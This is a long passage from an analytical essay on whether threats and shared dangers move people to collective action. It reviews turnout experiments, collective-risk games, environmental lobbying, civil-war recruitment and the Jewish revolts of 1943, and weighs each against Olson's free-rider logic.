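| Voting, November 2010 | 17,117 | 37.2% | 38.0% |
| Carbon pollution rule, December 2011 | 1,040 | 20.8% | 19.3% |
| Oil and gas waste rule, January 2012 | 974 | 20.2% | 26.0% |
| Oil and gas waste rule, April 2012 | 2,057 | 22.9% | 23.3% |

Only the difference in January 2012 was statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when Mann and colleagues used the same scripts on twice as many people in April. Across all four experiments, the negative script raised participation by an average of 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. The true effect could easily be zero and is unlikely to be much above 2.5 points. People in a separate sample described the negative scripts in more negative terms, so the callers' wording wasn't simply too subtle to notice.

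Other research on turnout is similarly mixed. Mann and colleagues cite a 2007 review of dozens of studies of negative campaign advertising, with findings ranging from lower to higher turnout. In another experiment, urging people not to let others decide worked no better than urging them to take part in deciding. An appeal to shame seemed to bring out more voters than an appeal to pride, though this depended on who received it. But shame, unlike a warning about policy, is a selective incentive that falls only on the person who fails to vote.

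The telephone experiments are good evidence against the idea that describing the same stakes as a loss makes people much more likely to act. They are weaker evidence against Tilly, because in the three campaigns aimed at the governor, both scripts said that she wanted to dismantle an existing rule, so everyone heard about a threat. More than a fifth of the people reached agreed to be connected, but the experiments can't show how much the threat contributed because they had no comparison group that heard of no threat.

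### Pairing a threat with something to hope for

A warning may move more people to act if it comes with a prospect of improvement. The political scientist Vanessa Cruz Nichols tested this among Latino adults in the United States. Many scholars attribute the immigrant-rights marches of 2006, which drew an estimated 3.5 to 5.1 million Latinos, to a bill in Congress that would have made it a crime to be in the country without legal status. Cruz Nichols objects in an unpublished draft, *Rising to the Challenge*, that studies crediting the threat can't separate its effect from that of any better policies advocates were promoting at the same time.

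In her first experiment, in 2016, 1,015 people read one of four texts: an alert about a bill to end birthright citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants, an alert about a bill to give undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship, an alert about both bills, or a control text about smartphone apps. The combined alert increased willingness to join a march by 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. It also increased willingness to talk about politics with friends or family by 0.07, but had no reliable effect on willingness to volunteer or vote.

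Cruz Nichols also offered participants the chance to send an electronic postcard to their senators. Those who had read the combined alert were about 10 percentage points more likely to send one than those in any of the other three groups. Neither the threat nor the opportunity had a detectable effect by itself. This is a large difference in behavior, though sending a postcard at the end of an online survey takes very little effort. The combined alert might also have been more engaging because it was longer and described two bills, but she reports that the result held in a later check in which every alert described two bills and was equally long.

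Her second experiment, in late 2017, did not repeat the success. She asked 1,351 people to write about a time when the immigration debate had made them feel fearful, hopeful, or both, or about something that made them feel relaxed. Writing about both fear and hope had no significant effect overall on what people were willing to do or on whether they sent a postcard. Writing about fear alone made them more likely to send one. When she divided the sample by party, writing about both made Democrats more willing to talk about politics but not more likely to send a postcard.

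These results are weak evidence either way. Cruz Nichols analysed only the 978 people who wrote more than two words, and if some prompts were harder to answer than others, the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The second experiment also asked people to recall an emotion, whereas the first told them about a particular bill they could support, so people in the second could feel hopeful without knowing what to ask a senator for.

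### From concern to action

A warning can make people more concerned without making them act, because it may change more than one term in the inequality p(G + D) > C. It is meant to make people notice D, the loss they face, but it may also make C, the cost of acting, feel higher, as Levine and Kline think it does for people whose health already limits them. If the danger seems overwhelming, the warning may also lower people's estimate of p, the chance of success. Cruz Nichols was concerned with this effect on p and drew on an experiment by Vasi and Macy, in which a message about a crisis made people more likely to act only if another message assured them that acting together would help. Tezcür's finding that threat mattered among Kurdish militants who had a sense of efficacy is consistent with this, though the militants faced far greater risks.

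People may also withdraw from politics when their fear passes a certain level. In *How to Sound the Alarms*, Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz (2020) cite a study of Arab Americans by Azab and Santoro, in which moderate fear made people more likely to take part in politics and high fear made them less likely to. Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz argue that research on Latino politics has overestimated the effect of threat because it relies heavily on two periods when threatened people did mobilize, California in the mid-1990s and the whole country in 2006. At other times, fear that a relative will be deported has led even American citizens to avoid doctors, the police and their children's teachers. The same people may still go to a protest, where they can be more anonymous than in a doctor's office. Fear can therefore reduce one kind of public activity without reducing another, and a researcher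 who measures only one may misjudge its effect.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments with letters, emails and phone calls changed only what people read or heard, not what they stood to lose. The women in Ohio had the same rights at risk whichever letter they opened. A family that fears deportation has much more at stake than someone deciding whether to sign a petition, and may also have much more to fear from being seen to act.

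## Can a shared danger overcome free riding?

Even a family that fears deportation has Olson's reason to let other people do the protesting. The inequality p(G + D) > C leaves out this temptation, since it describes a whole group. For a single person who faces a loss D and seeks nothing new, the condition for joining is

q·D + s > c.

Here q is how much his participation raises the chance of success, s is any private reward for taking part, and c is his private cost.

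### Why a larger danger is not enough

Suppose a government plan will cost a city resident $50,000 unless protesters stop it. To join the protest, he must give up an evening worth $20 to him, and his presence raises the chance of success by one in 100,000. Without a private reward, his expected gain from going is only $50,000 ÷ 100,000 = $0.50. If the danger is ten times greater, his expected gain is $5, and he still stays at home. The danger alone would persuade him to go only if he stood to lose more than $2 million.

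The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes he cares only about his own loss. Suppose 100,000 other residents face the same loss, and he gives each of their losses one hundredth of the weight of his own. Together their losses count 1,000 times as much as his, which raises the shared stake from $0.50 to about $500. So even slight concern for strangers can defeat the argument for staying at home, provided q is as large as one in 100,000. Nobody knows the actual value of q, and in many campaigns it is probably much smaller.

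### How a danger can change the calculation

In a war or a prison camp, staying passive can be as deadly as acting. A night patrol that guards only its members' houses creates a similar but smaller risk for people who don't join. Avoiding that risk is a selective incentive, which adds to s, so Olson's logic still holds.

A danger can also raise q. If a river is about to flood a hamlet and all twenty adults are needed to build an embankment in time, the effort fails if any one of them stays home. Each compares a night's work with the loss of his house, and self-interest is enough to make him help, as long as he expects the other nineteen to come. Game theorists call this a coordination game, as opposed to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

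Because expectations matter so much in the hamlet, it helps that everyone can see the water rising and knows that the neighbours see it too. A sudden public danger changes what people know about each other without changing what they want, so it also fits Olson's assumptions. In a large city, where one person hardly affects the result, the same knowledge may have no effect, or may even encourage people to leave the work to their worried neighbours.

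Duty and blame are harder to classify. If friends will think less of someone who stays at home, their disapproval is a private penalty and belongs in s. A sense of duty that motivates people even when nobody is watching can also go into s, but then the theory can explain almost anything, because a researcher can attribute any puzzling protest to a duty that no one observed. Two other explanations plainly contradict Olson's assumptions. People may care about losses that fall on others, or they may greatly overestimate how much their own contribution matters.

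### Groups that could lose their savings

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced a game in which a group can avert a shared loss by paying enough into a common fund. Each of six players received €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing the rest, depending on the version of the game. Most groups missed the target. Even at 90% risk, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the 90% version as its baseline.

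The versions with lower risks are poor tests of free riding. If everyone pays an equal share of €20, everyone keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. A group facing a 10% risk does better by ignoring the danger, so its failure to reach the target may be good sense rather than selfishness. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of AI agents playing this kind of game, also puts the break-even point at a 50% risk.

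At 90%, many groups failed even though all six players would have been better off succeeding. One possible reason is that each player could hope the others would cover for him. If one paid nothing, the other five could still reach the target by paying €24 each, which would leave them with €16 each instead of an average of €4. The free rider would keep his whole €40. But if two or three players take this gamble, the others may give up.

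A later experiment is a better test of whether a greater danger increases cooperation, because it compared two risks that were both worth averting. In 2018, 286 people in Spain played a similar game once a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed every day. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group that contributed 300 points was safe. If a group fell short, the risk of losing everything was 90% in half of the rounds and 60% in the other half. Players who each contributed an equal share of 50 points kept the other 50. If nobody contributed, they would keep an average of 40 points under the lower risk and 10 under the higher one.

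People contributed more under the higher risk, and their beliefs about what others did and expected became more consistent and accurate. When the risk rose halfway through, contributions rose at once, but when the risk fell, contributions declined more slowly. The researchers attribute the slow decline to the stronger norms that had developed under high risk. If so, the habit of cooperating may last for a while after a danger has eased.

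Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment exactly with 293 new people from the same population in June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. They expected a real danger outside the game to make people more cooperative within it, but contributions and the chance of reaching the target stayed about the same, although norms were slightly stronger. The new sample showed the same link between norms and contributions.

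This is evidence against the idea that living through a shared danger makes people generally more willing to help strangers, though they may still cooperate against the danger itself. Vriens and colleagues cite a study in which people with personal exposure to Covid-19 gave a larger share of a bonus to Covid relief, and a meta-analysis of 16 papers in which people affected by war violence behaved more generously in experimental games. They suggest that disease may differ from war or flooding because people who get close enough to help may catch it.

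Looming failure also seems to raise contributions more among people who are already willing to contribute than among free riders. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game with groups of 3, 7 and 11 players, some of which could exchange simple messages. Groups that could communicate kept paying even when far behind, though larger groups found it harder to coordinate. As failure approached, cooperative and altruistic players increased their payments, while free riders' payments stayed flat.

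### A known threshold

If everyone knows the threshold at which a danger strikes, each contribution can decide whether it is avoided. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe" when the benefit of staying clear of the threshold is very high. Uncertainty about the threshold removes this advantage.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested both claims with 400 students in Germany. Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member 5 cents. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

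Contributing an equal share of 15 chips costs each member €6. If the other nine contribute their shares and one member contributes nothing, he saves the €6 but loses €15.75, because the group misses the threshold and earns less from chips. He therefore does best by contributing, even if he doesn't care about the others.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had contributed. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Including the usual 5 cents, an expensive chip returned 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 to the group, but cost its buyer €1. The danger was as large as before, but each player now had a reason to let the others contribute instead.

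Two further versions made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then compared two of the original versions with a game representing gradual climate change. This game had no catastrophe, and each chip brought only its ordinary 5 cents per player.

| Version of the game | Average proposed target | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
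|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 116 | 49 | — |
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but contributed about half as much. About four in five of them broke their pledges, compared with one in fifty of those who knew the threshold. Their proposals suggest that they had noticed the danger. The prospect of catastrophe raised contributions from 49 to 77, but this was not enough to save any group. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no detectable harm.

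Collective action may tolerate some uncertainty about the threshold. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that it would succeed when uncertainty is small and fail when it is large, and they found that behaviour changed sharply around the predicted dividing line. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) argue more generally, on theoretical grounds, that how risk falls as contributions add up can decide whether cooperation is feasible.

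The proposals and pledges may partly explain the high success rate in these games, compared with about half of the groups in the 2008 experiment at 90% risk. Barrett and Dannenberg say that avoiding a known threshold is virtually assured if the cost is low relative to the benefit and the players can communicate. They were thinking of countries, and a known threshold is much less useful to a mass movement. Both failures under the fully certain threshold happened because one person contributed far less than pledged. These were 2 of the 200 people who played the two versions with a certain threshold. If 1% of people behave this way, the chance of including at least one is about 10% for a group of ten and 63% for a group of 100, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. A large group can allow for this by aiming above the threshold, but then no single contribution is decisive and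 self-interest again favours staying out.

When there is no natural incentive to cooperate, people can sometimes build one into an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, so a country that stayed out lost trade in addition to bearing its share of the harm from ozone damage.

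### Doing good and refraining from harm

People may also treat a shared benefit and a shared harm differently even when the payoffs are identical. In the working paper *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni 1994), 80 economics students played a game in groups of five for ten rounds. Each round, every student divided 60 tokens between themselves and the group. A token they kept earned them one cent, while a token they gave to the group earned each of the five members half a cent. A student who cared only about their own earnings would keep every token.

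Half of the students heard the game described in terms of helping the group. The other half heard that each token they kept would take half a cent from every other member, and that everyone would receive a fixed 120 cents per round, which made the two games mathematically the same. Students gave the group 33.6% of their tokens on average in the positive version and 16.2% in the negative one. In an average round, 34.5% of students gave nothing in the positive version, compared with 63.5% in the negative version, where the share reached 90% by the last round. Only one of the 80 students answered a later test of the incentives incorrectly, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing a good deed more than they enjoy not doing a bad one.

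A follow-up with nearly the same title, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, found the same overall difference, but it came mainly from people with an individualistic outlook and was not significant among those with a cooperative one. Other results point the opposite way. In a 1986 experiment by Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer, people left more in a shared pool when choosing how much to take from it than when choosing how much to give. The games differ in other respects too, and there is no settled rule about which description produces more cooperation.

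*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* reports two experiments that found marked differences between providing a shared good and maintaining one that already exists. Its examples of maintenance include limiting energy consumption and antibiotic use. In such cases, group members cause the danger themselves, and each has to give something up to reduce it. Resisting a landlord or a mining company is different, because a villager who stays at home does not directly harm his neighbours. Andreoni's result is therefore more relevant to why people fail to limit their own pollution than to whether they will protest against someone else's.

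### Rivals and nature

Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, tested whether people cooperate more readily against human opponents than against impersonal dangers. They put 120 people in Canada into groups of three and told them that each group was a business that might go bankrupt. The instructions described the danger as rival firms for half of the groups and as running out of money in an uncertain economy for the other half. There were no actual rivals, the incentives were identical, and less than 6% of the text differed.

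In each of 20 rounds, players received 50 or 80 laboratory dollars and could contribute any amount to a common fund. Each dollar contributed returned 50 cents to every member and reduced the group's risk of failure by half a percentage point. If the group failed, everyone lost their earnings from that round and the one before. Contributing a dollar therefore cost a player a net 50 cents, but the reduced risk was worth more than that to anyone with over $100 at stake across the two rounds. In a group this small, a serious danger could make contributing worthwhile even for an entirely selfish player.

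People cooperated more when the instructions mentioned rivals, particularly when the risk was low. The payoffs can't account for this difference, so Olson's logic alone can't easily explain it. Barclay and Benard suggest that people have an evolved sensitivity to rival groups, which can gain from another group's loss and may attack again if they meet no resistance. A simpler possibility is that words about competition made people try harder. The experiment also involved small groups and money rather than physical danger, but it suggests that a danger from human opponents may reduce free riding more than an equal danger without them.

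If danger makes members cooperate, their leaders have a reason to exaggerate it. Players in this experiment could pay to make the announced risk higher or lower than the real risk. Overall, they exaggerated the threats from rivals and from economic conditions to about the same extent, but high-ranking players, who started with the larger sum, exaggerated the threat from rivals more than low-ranking players did. A leader's warning is therefore weaker evidence of danger than rising water that everyone can see. Members who discover the exaggeration may also discount the next warning. Miller and Krosnick similarly thought that repeated appeals could lead to threat fatigue.

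### Who paid for the environmental lobbies?

Environmental groups in the United States have persuaded large numbers of people to pay for benefits they would have received anyway. In a 1979 chapter, Robert Cameron Mitchell attributed this to the nature of environmental harms, an argument he developed in a later paper. Mitchell argues in *Environmental Mobilization in the United States* that many of these harms are especially threatening because people can't avoid them. Someone who doesn't help pay for a public park merely goes without one, but someone who doesn't help fight air pollution has to breathe it. Some harms are also irreversible, such as the loss of a wilderness, and people believe others could be catastrophic, such as the destruction of the ozone layer.

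Mitchell used three surveys from 1978 and 1980 to test the idea, drawn from prospect theory, that people join environmental groups because they expect to lose environmental quality. If so, joining should depend on whether people expect conditions to get worse, not on how bad conditions are now. All four of his comparisons of members with nonmembers and with potential members supported the hypothesis, though he said none of the surveys was entirely suitable for testing it. Members might also have become more pessimistic after joining because of what the groups sent them.

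The combined membership of 11 national groups rose from 819,000 in 1969 to 1,994,000 in 1983. It is impressive that so many people overcame the temptation to free ride, but even if nobody belonged to two groups, they were less than 1% of the American population. Concern was much more widespread. In a 1988 poll that Mitchell cites, 46% of Americans expected the environment to get worse over the following decade, and 18% expected it to get better.

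Mitchell recognized that joining was unusually easy, since a person only had to read a letter, write a cheque and post it in a prepaid envelope. He argued that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because groups concerned with gun control, disarmament and civil liberties recruited far fewer people. But the comparison with disarmament also counts against his own account. A nuclear war would be unavoidable for most of its victims, irreversible and catastrophic, so these features cannot by themselves explain why one cause attracts more paying members than another. In the inequality, they increase D but leave q almost unchanged.

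Smith (1985), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the “Green Lobby”*, considers Mitchell's explanation alongside several others, including imperfect information. A donor who greatly overestimates what his $20 will achieve has a self-interested, though mistaken, reason to give it. Someone who cares about strangers or future generations can have a reason to give without making that mistake. Membership figures don't show whether people gave for either of these reasons or because they would have felt guilty throwing away a fundraising letter.

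### Who protested against nuclear power?

Surveys of protesters can give more direct evidence of their reasons. For *Soft Incentives and Collective Action*, Opp (1986) surveyed 398 opponents of nuclear power in West Germany. He argued that "soft incentives" affected participation, in addition to the easily measured material rewards, such as money, that economists had mostly used to explain it. Soft incentives included people's belief that they ought to protest, the expectations of those whose opinions they valued, and the approval or disapproval of those around them. Opp measured several of these directly and found that they helped to explain who took part.

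Everyone in the survey already opposed nuclear power, so opposition alone couldn't explain the differences in participation. Soft incentives, such as friends' expectations, could explain them, but a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether the incentives or the participation came first. Someone who goes to protests makes friends there who then expect him at the next one.

Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, reached a different conclusion using a West German panel survey. Protest depended on how much people wanted the shared benefit and how important they thought it was to take part. Selective incentives such as money and social pressure had little influence. Because a panel survey interviews the same people more than once, it is better suited to establishing what came before the protest. But this one covered political protest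 in general rather than opposition to nuclear power, so it doesn't directly refute Opp.

The two studies have different implications for Olson's argument. If friends' expectations bring people out, his logic still holds, but with a wider list of rewards and penalties, and a danger should mobilize people best where they talk about it with neighbours or workmates who will notice their absence. If people come out because they want the result and think their own participation is important, they are ignoring how small q is, overestimating it, or treating participation as a duty. A greater danger could then bring many of them out directly, contrary to the worked example. Neither survey varied the danger, so neither can show how much difference it would make.

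### Which dangers reduce free riding?

The best evidence that danger reduces free riding comes from groups of three to ten people in which each person could see how their contribution protected them. A private penalty for not taking part should have the same effect in a group of any size. Describing the danger as a human rival may also help, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one small experiment. When everyone shares a danger and no one knows how much effort would avert it, people tend to propose ambitious action and leave much of it to others. Free riding may be even harder to overcome when people create the danger through their own consumption.

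City dwellers rarely know how many marchers it would take to stop a government plan, so a large protest usually lacks the conditions that reduced free riding in the laboratory. Organizers can recreate some of those conditions by dividing the work among small groups. If twenty households on one street have to keep a roadblock going overnight, one household's absence may leave the road open, and the neighbours will know who was missing.

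A mass protest can also grow while nearly everyone continues to free ride. In the worked example, the shared stake was worth $0.50 to each resident and going cost $20, so only people who valued the company or the sense of duty at more than $19.50 would go. When the danger became ten times greater, the stake rose to $5 and that threshold fell to $15. If 2% of the residents of a city of one million value these things at between $15 and $19.50, the greater danger brings out 20,000 more people, although most residents still lack sufficient reason to join them.

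## What do people do when staying passive is as dangerous as acting?

In the joining condition q·D + s > c, c is the private cost of taking part compared with staying at home. A city resident who skips a march is safe, so for him c includes the whole risk of arrest or injury. A villager in a civil war may be killed even if he stays at home. If his chance of dying is r₁ as a rebel and r₀ otherwise, only the difference, r₁ − r₀, counts towards c. When rebels face a 5% risk and other people a 1% risk, joining raises his risk of dying by four percentage points. If other people's risk also rises to 5%, joining adds no danger. If it rises further, self-interest favours joining even for someone who doesn't care whether the rebels win.

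Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argue that in many insurgencies staying passive is nearly as dangerous as joining the rebels. Scholars had usually assumed that rebels take great risks and bystanders don't, which made mass recruitment hard to explain. But guerrillas hide among civilians, and soldiers who can't tell them apart may punish a whole village, or every young man in it. Being innocent then gives little protection, and joining the rebels may give more, because they warn their members of raids and provide hiding places, escape routes and training.

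People with nothing to hide can be the easiest to catch. Kalyvas and Kocher quote a Greek villager who remembered a German raid that caught only the men without ties to the partisans, because the others slept outside the village at night. In El Salvador, where waves of protest had preceded the civil war, the army murdered the inhabitants of El Mozote who had neither left, nor joined the guerrillas, nor supported the government. Rebels sometimes exploit such violence. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, forced people who evaded its taxes to stay in hamlets that the government army was shelling, which created a selective incentive to pay the rebels.

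### Who died in Vietnam and Greece?

Kalyvas and Kocher's most detailed evidence comes from the Phoenix Program, an American and South Vietnamese effort to identify secret Vietcong agents and capture or kill them. From 1971 its managers marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified him. The program's database records what had happened to each suspect by the time it closed.

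| Outcome | Confirmed suspects (8,079) | Unconfirmed suspects (50,889) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

The people under weaker suspicion were more than four times as likely to die as the confirmed suspects. Kalyvas and Kocher think this is because most confirmed suspects really were agents and had an organization to hide them, while many of the others were innocent and had no such help.

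Two assumptions are enough to support the direction of this result. The first is that real agents made up a larger share of the confirmed list than of the unconfirmed one. The second is that agents faced the same chance of death or capture on either list, as did innocent people. The overall rate of death or capture was 5.9% on the confirmed list and 52.5% on the unconfirmed one. Each figure is a weighted average of the rates for agents and innocent people, so under these assumptions the rate for agents was at most 5.9% and the rate for innocent people was at least 52.5%. Kalyvas and Kocher also estimate that the program killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. That ratio is much less secure, because it requires the mix of agents and innocents to have differed between the lists by the same odds ratio as the outcomes did, and nothing in the records confirms this.

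The second assumption could also be wrong. Confirmation took time, so perhaps only suspects who stayed alive and free long enough were confirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher can't rule this out, but they point out that the program kept collecting information about prisoners. Even so, fewer than 1% of captured suspects were confirmed, compared with 3.4% of those killed. Alternatively, senior agents may have been both better known and better protected. The database gives this little support, since accounting for a suspect's supposed rank hardly changed the results.

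Even if Kalyvas and Kocher are right about the list, they haven't shown that an ordinary villager was in more danger than a Vietcong member, because most villagers weren't on it and Phoenix accounted for a small part of the war's violence. To compare whole populations, they turned to the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where a communist-led resistance army fought militias allied with the German occupiers in 1943 and 1944. There the two sides killed about 4.8% of civilian men of military age, while 34 of an estimated 800 local fighters, or 4.25%, died in combat.

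So few fighters died that the small gap between these rates means little, but roughly equal rates would be enough to support the argument. Kalyvas and Kocher's estimate of 500 local rebels is a weak point, because that was roughly the full strength of a regiment that also recruited in a neighbouring region. If only half of its men came from the Argolid, the 20 local rebels who died were 8% of the local rebels, and joining was more dangerous than staying out.

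If joining a rebel army is often no more dangerous than staying out, the small size of these armies needs explaining. Kalyvas and Kocher suggest that rebels with few weapons and supplies cannot use every volunteer, and may turn away people who want only protection. Rebels too weak to protect anyone will also fail to attract recruits, and civilians will flee or side with the government, as many did in Guatemala and Peru.

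These arguments apply to guerrilla war. Kalyvas and Kocher accept that in a riot or a violent protest, people can usually reduce their risk greatly by staying at home, unless a mob is hunting their group. Most protesters studied elsewhere in the literature on threat had that choice.

### Revolt without hope of winning

Unlike the rebels in Greece, who could hope to survive the war, most of the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto in April 1943 expected to die whatever they did. Einwohner (2003), in *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943*, uses their revolt to argue that collective action does not always require an opportunity. In her account, the fighters rebelled because they had concluded that there was no hope, and they saw fighting as an honourable way to die.

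A fighter who will die anyway risks only the time he has left, so C in the group inequality p(G + D) > C is close to zero. The chance of success, p, was also close to zero, which would otherwise seem to rule out such a revolt. With both sides of the inequality so small, a motive that would normally be too weak to matter can decide the question. Fighters could also gain honour by fighting, whether or not they won. Appeals to honour are hard to test, for the same reason as appeals to duty, but here the organizers invoked honour in their calls to revolt, so the evidence doesn't depend on guessing at motives afterwards.

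Even when people face certain death, resisting can still harm others. The Germans punished whole communities for resistance, so a man who had accepted his own death might still hold back because a revolt could get his parents or children killed sooner. This may help explain why armed resistance appealed mainly to young people without families to look after.

The revolts in the death camps offered a chance of survival as well as honour. Prisoners rose at Treblinka in August 1943 and at Sobibór that October. At Sobibór roughly 300 escaped, and about 50 of them survived the war. A prisoner who was sure to die if he stayed had a selfish reason to join, even at those odds. Thomas Maher (2010) studied both revolts, together with Auschwitz, in *Threat, Resistance, and Mobilization*, which Almeida lists among studies that treat threats as a primary cause of mobilization. At Auschwitz, the prisoners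 whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria revolted in October 1944, knowing that the SS regularly killed and replaced such workers. The wider camp underground did not rise with them. Prisoners with other work could still hope to live until the Soviet army arrived.

### Five judgements about a threat

To find out why some people facing death revolted and others didn't, Einwohner and Maher (2011), in *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence*, compared two places where Jews resisted, the Warsaw Ghetto and Sobibór, with two where they did not, the Łódź Ghetto and the Bełżec death camp. They found mass resistance only when and where Jews correctly assessed the threats facing them. From the comparison they drew five dimensions of threat, which correspond roughly to these questions:

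- severity: how bad will the harm be?
- temporality: when will it come?
- applicability: will it fall on people like me?
- malleability: can anything we do change it?
- credibility: should we believe the reports?

By early 1943, people in the Warsaw ghetto had answers to most of these questions. The Germans had sent about 265,000 people from the ghetto to Treblinka the previous summer, and escapees had brought back news of the killings there. Those who remained could no longer believe that the next trains would take them to a new settlement.

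The Germans had sealed the Łódź ghetto more tightly, so less news got in. The head of its Jewish council told people they would survive by working for the German war effort. A factory worker could therefore accept that the threat was severe but think it applied to others, or that he could avert it by working hard. He had some reason to think so. Łódź outlasted every other ghetto in Poland, and when the Germans emptied it in August 1944, the Soviet army had already reached the Vistula. If the Soviets had come a little sooner, the strategy that now looks like a misjudgement might have saved many thousands of people.

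Malleability can therefore discourage revolt as well as encourage it. People may fight if they believe resisting can avert a harm, but they have a reason to comply if they believe obeying can avert it. In the arithmetic of joining, hope of surviving through work lowers r₀, the risk of staying passive, and so makes revolt riskier by comparison.

Prisoners in the two camps also differed in what they knew. In the summer of 1943 the SS told the last prisoners at Bełżec that they were going to work elsewhere, then took them to Sobibór and shot them. Survivors of Sobibór recalled finding notes in the dead men's clothing that warned them not to believe such promises. The prisoners at Sobibór then knew what would happen to them when the camp closed, and they revolted a few months later.

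Einwohner and Maher's comparison covers only four cases, too few to show which of the five judgements matters most. Very few people survived Bełżec, so there is also much less testimony about what prisoners believed there than about what the rebels at Sobibór believed. Correct judgement may be necessary for revolt but not sufficient. In Vilna, activists planned an uprising inside the ghetto but could not carry it out.

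### Skills from earlier repression

Finkel (2015) argues in *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression* that skill explains why some new resistance groups last while others quickly fail, and that this skill comes from the kind of repression a community has already experienced. Selective repression, which targets particular people, is more likely than indiscriminate repression to produce skilled resisters. It includes surveillance, beatings, arrests and torture, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *The “Resister’s Toolkit”*. Activists who get through it have learned skills such as keeping secrets, which they can use when the state later attacks everyone.

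Finkel compared the undergrounds in the Minsk, Kraków and Białystok ghettos. Zionists in Białystok had already worked in secret before the Germans came, because the Soviets, who occupied eastern Poland from 1939 to 1941, repressed them. They later rebelled against the Germans and persuaded the local communists to join them. In Kraków, which the Soviets had not occupied, the Zionist underground was weak and unskilled, and it wanted to revolt but failed to.

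For a wider test, Finkel collected data on 1,005 ghettos and counted uprisings, which he defined as organized, open and armed resistance inside a ghetto.

| Region (1939 borders) | Ghettos | Uprisings | Share with an uprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Poland | 317 | 23 | 7.3% |
| Rest of Poland | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Soviet Union | 328 | 3 | 0.9% |

The pattern fits his theory, but he had no direct measure of skill. In an analysis of 339 Polish ghettos that allowed for their size, local politics and other features, the odds of an uprising were about 4.4 times as high in eastern Poland as elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 20.8, so the data don't quite rule out the possibility of no difference. Ghettos with more members of the Zionist Organization also had higher odds of an uprising. A ghetto's population and whether it had a wall or fence made no detectable difference.

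Better information could also explain part of this pattern. In eastern Poland the Germans often shot Jews close to their homes, while further west they mostly sent them by train to distant camps, so people in the east may have found it easier to recognize the threat. But the Germans also shot Jews near their homes in the Soviet Union, where uprisings were as rare as in western Poland. This supports Finkel's explanation, although he acknowledges that Soviet evacuation policy might be why uprisings were rare there.

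Skills can also come from elsewhere, as they did in Warsaw, which had never been under Soviet rule. Yad Vashem's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* notes that some members of the ŻZW, one of the ghetto's two main armed organizations, had served in the Polish army, and others had trained before the war in cells of the Irgun, a Zionist armed group.

### Does repression deter people or provoke them?

The effect of repression on protest depends partly on whether it also harms people who stay at home. Anger can also make people want to act even if they will suffer for it, while fear can keep them at home when the real risk is small.

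Scholars have proposed three main hypotheses about how repression affects opposition. The deterrence hypothesis holds that repression reduces opposition by making it more dangerous. The backlash hypothesis holds that repression increases opposition by creating grievances and turning bystanders into opponents. Historians of the Second World War have often favoured the backlash hypothesis. In France, many men joined the Resistance only after the Germans began conscripting workers, and a study of Greece that Kalyvas and Kocher quote concludes that reprisals fed hatred and "the desire for vengeance". The third hypothesis is an inverted U, in which moderate repression provokes people but extreme repression crushes or terrifies them.

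Contrary to the inverted U, Kalyvas and Kocher expect that very heavy violence may increase recruitment, provided that the rebels survive as an organization and want more members. They also expect more accurate repression to reduce recruitment, because it is then safer to stay out. If Finkel's theory is right, such repression may hurt the state later, because the activists who survive it are better prepared for the next conflict.

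### A threshold in Chechnya

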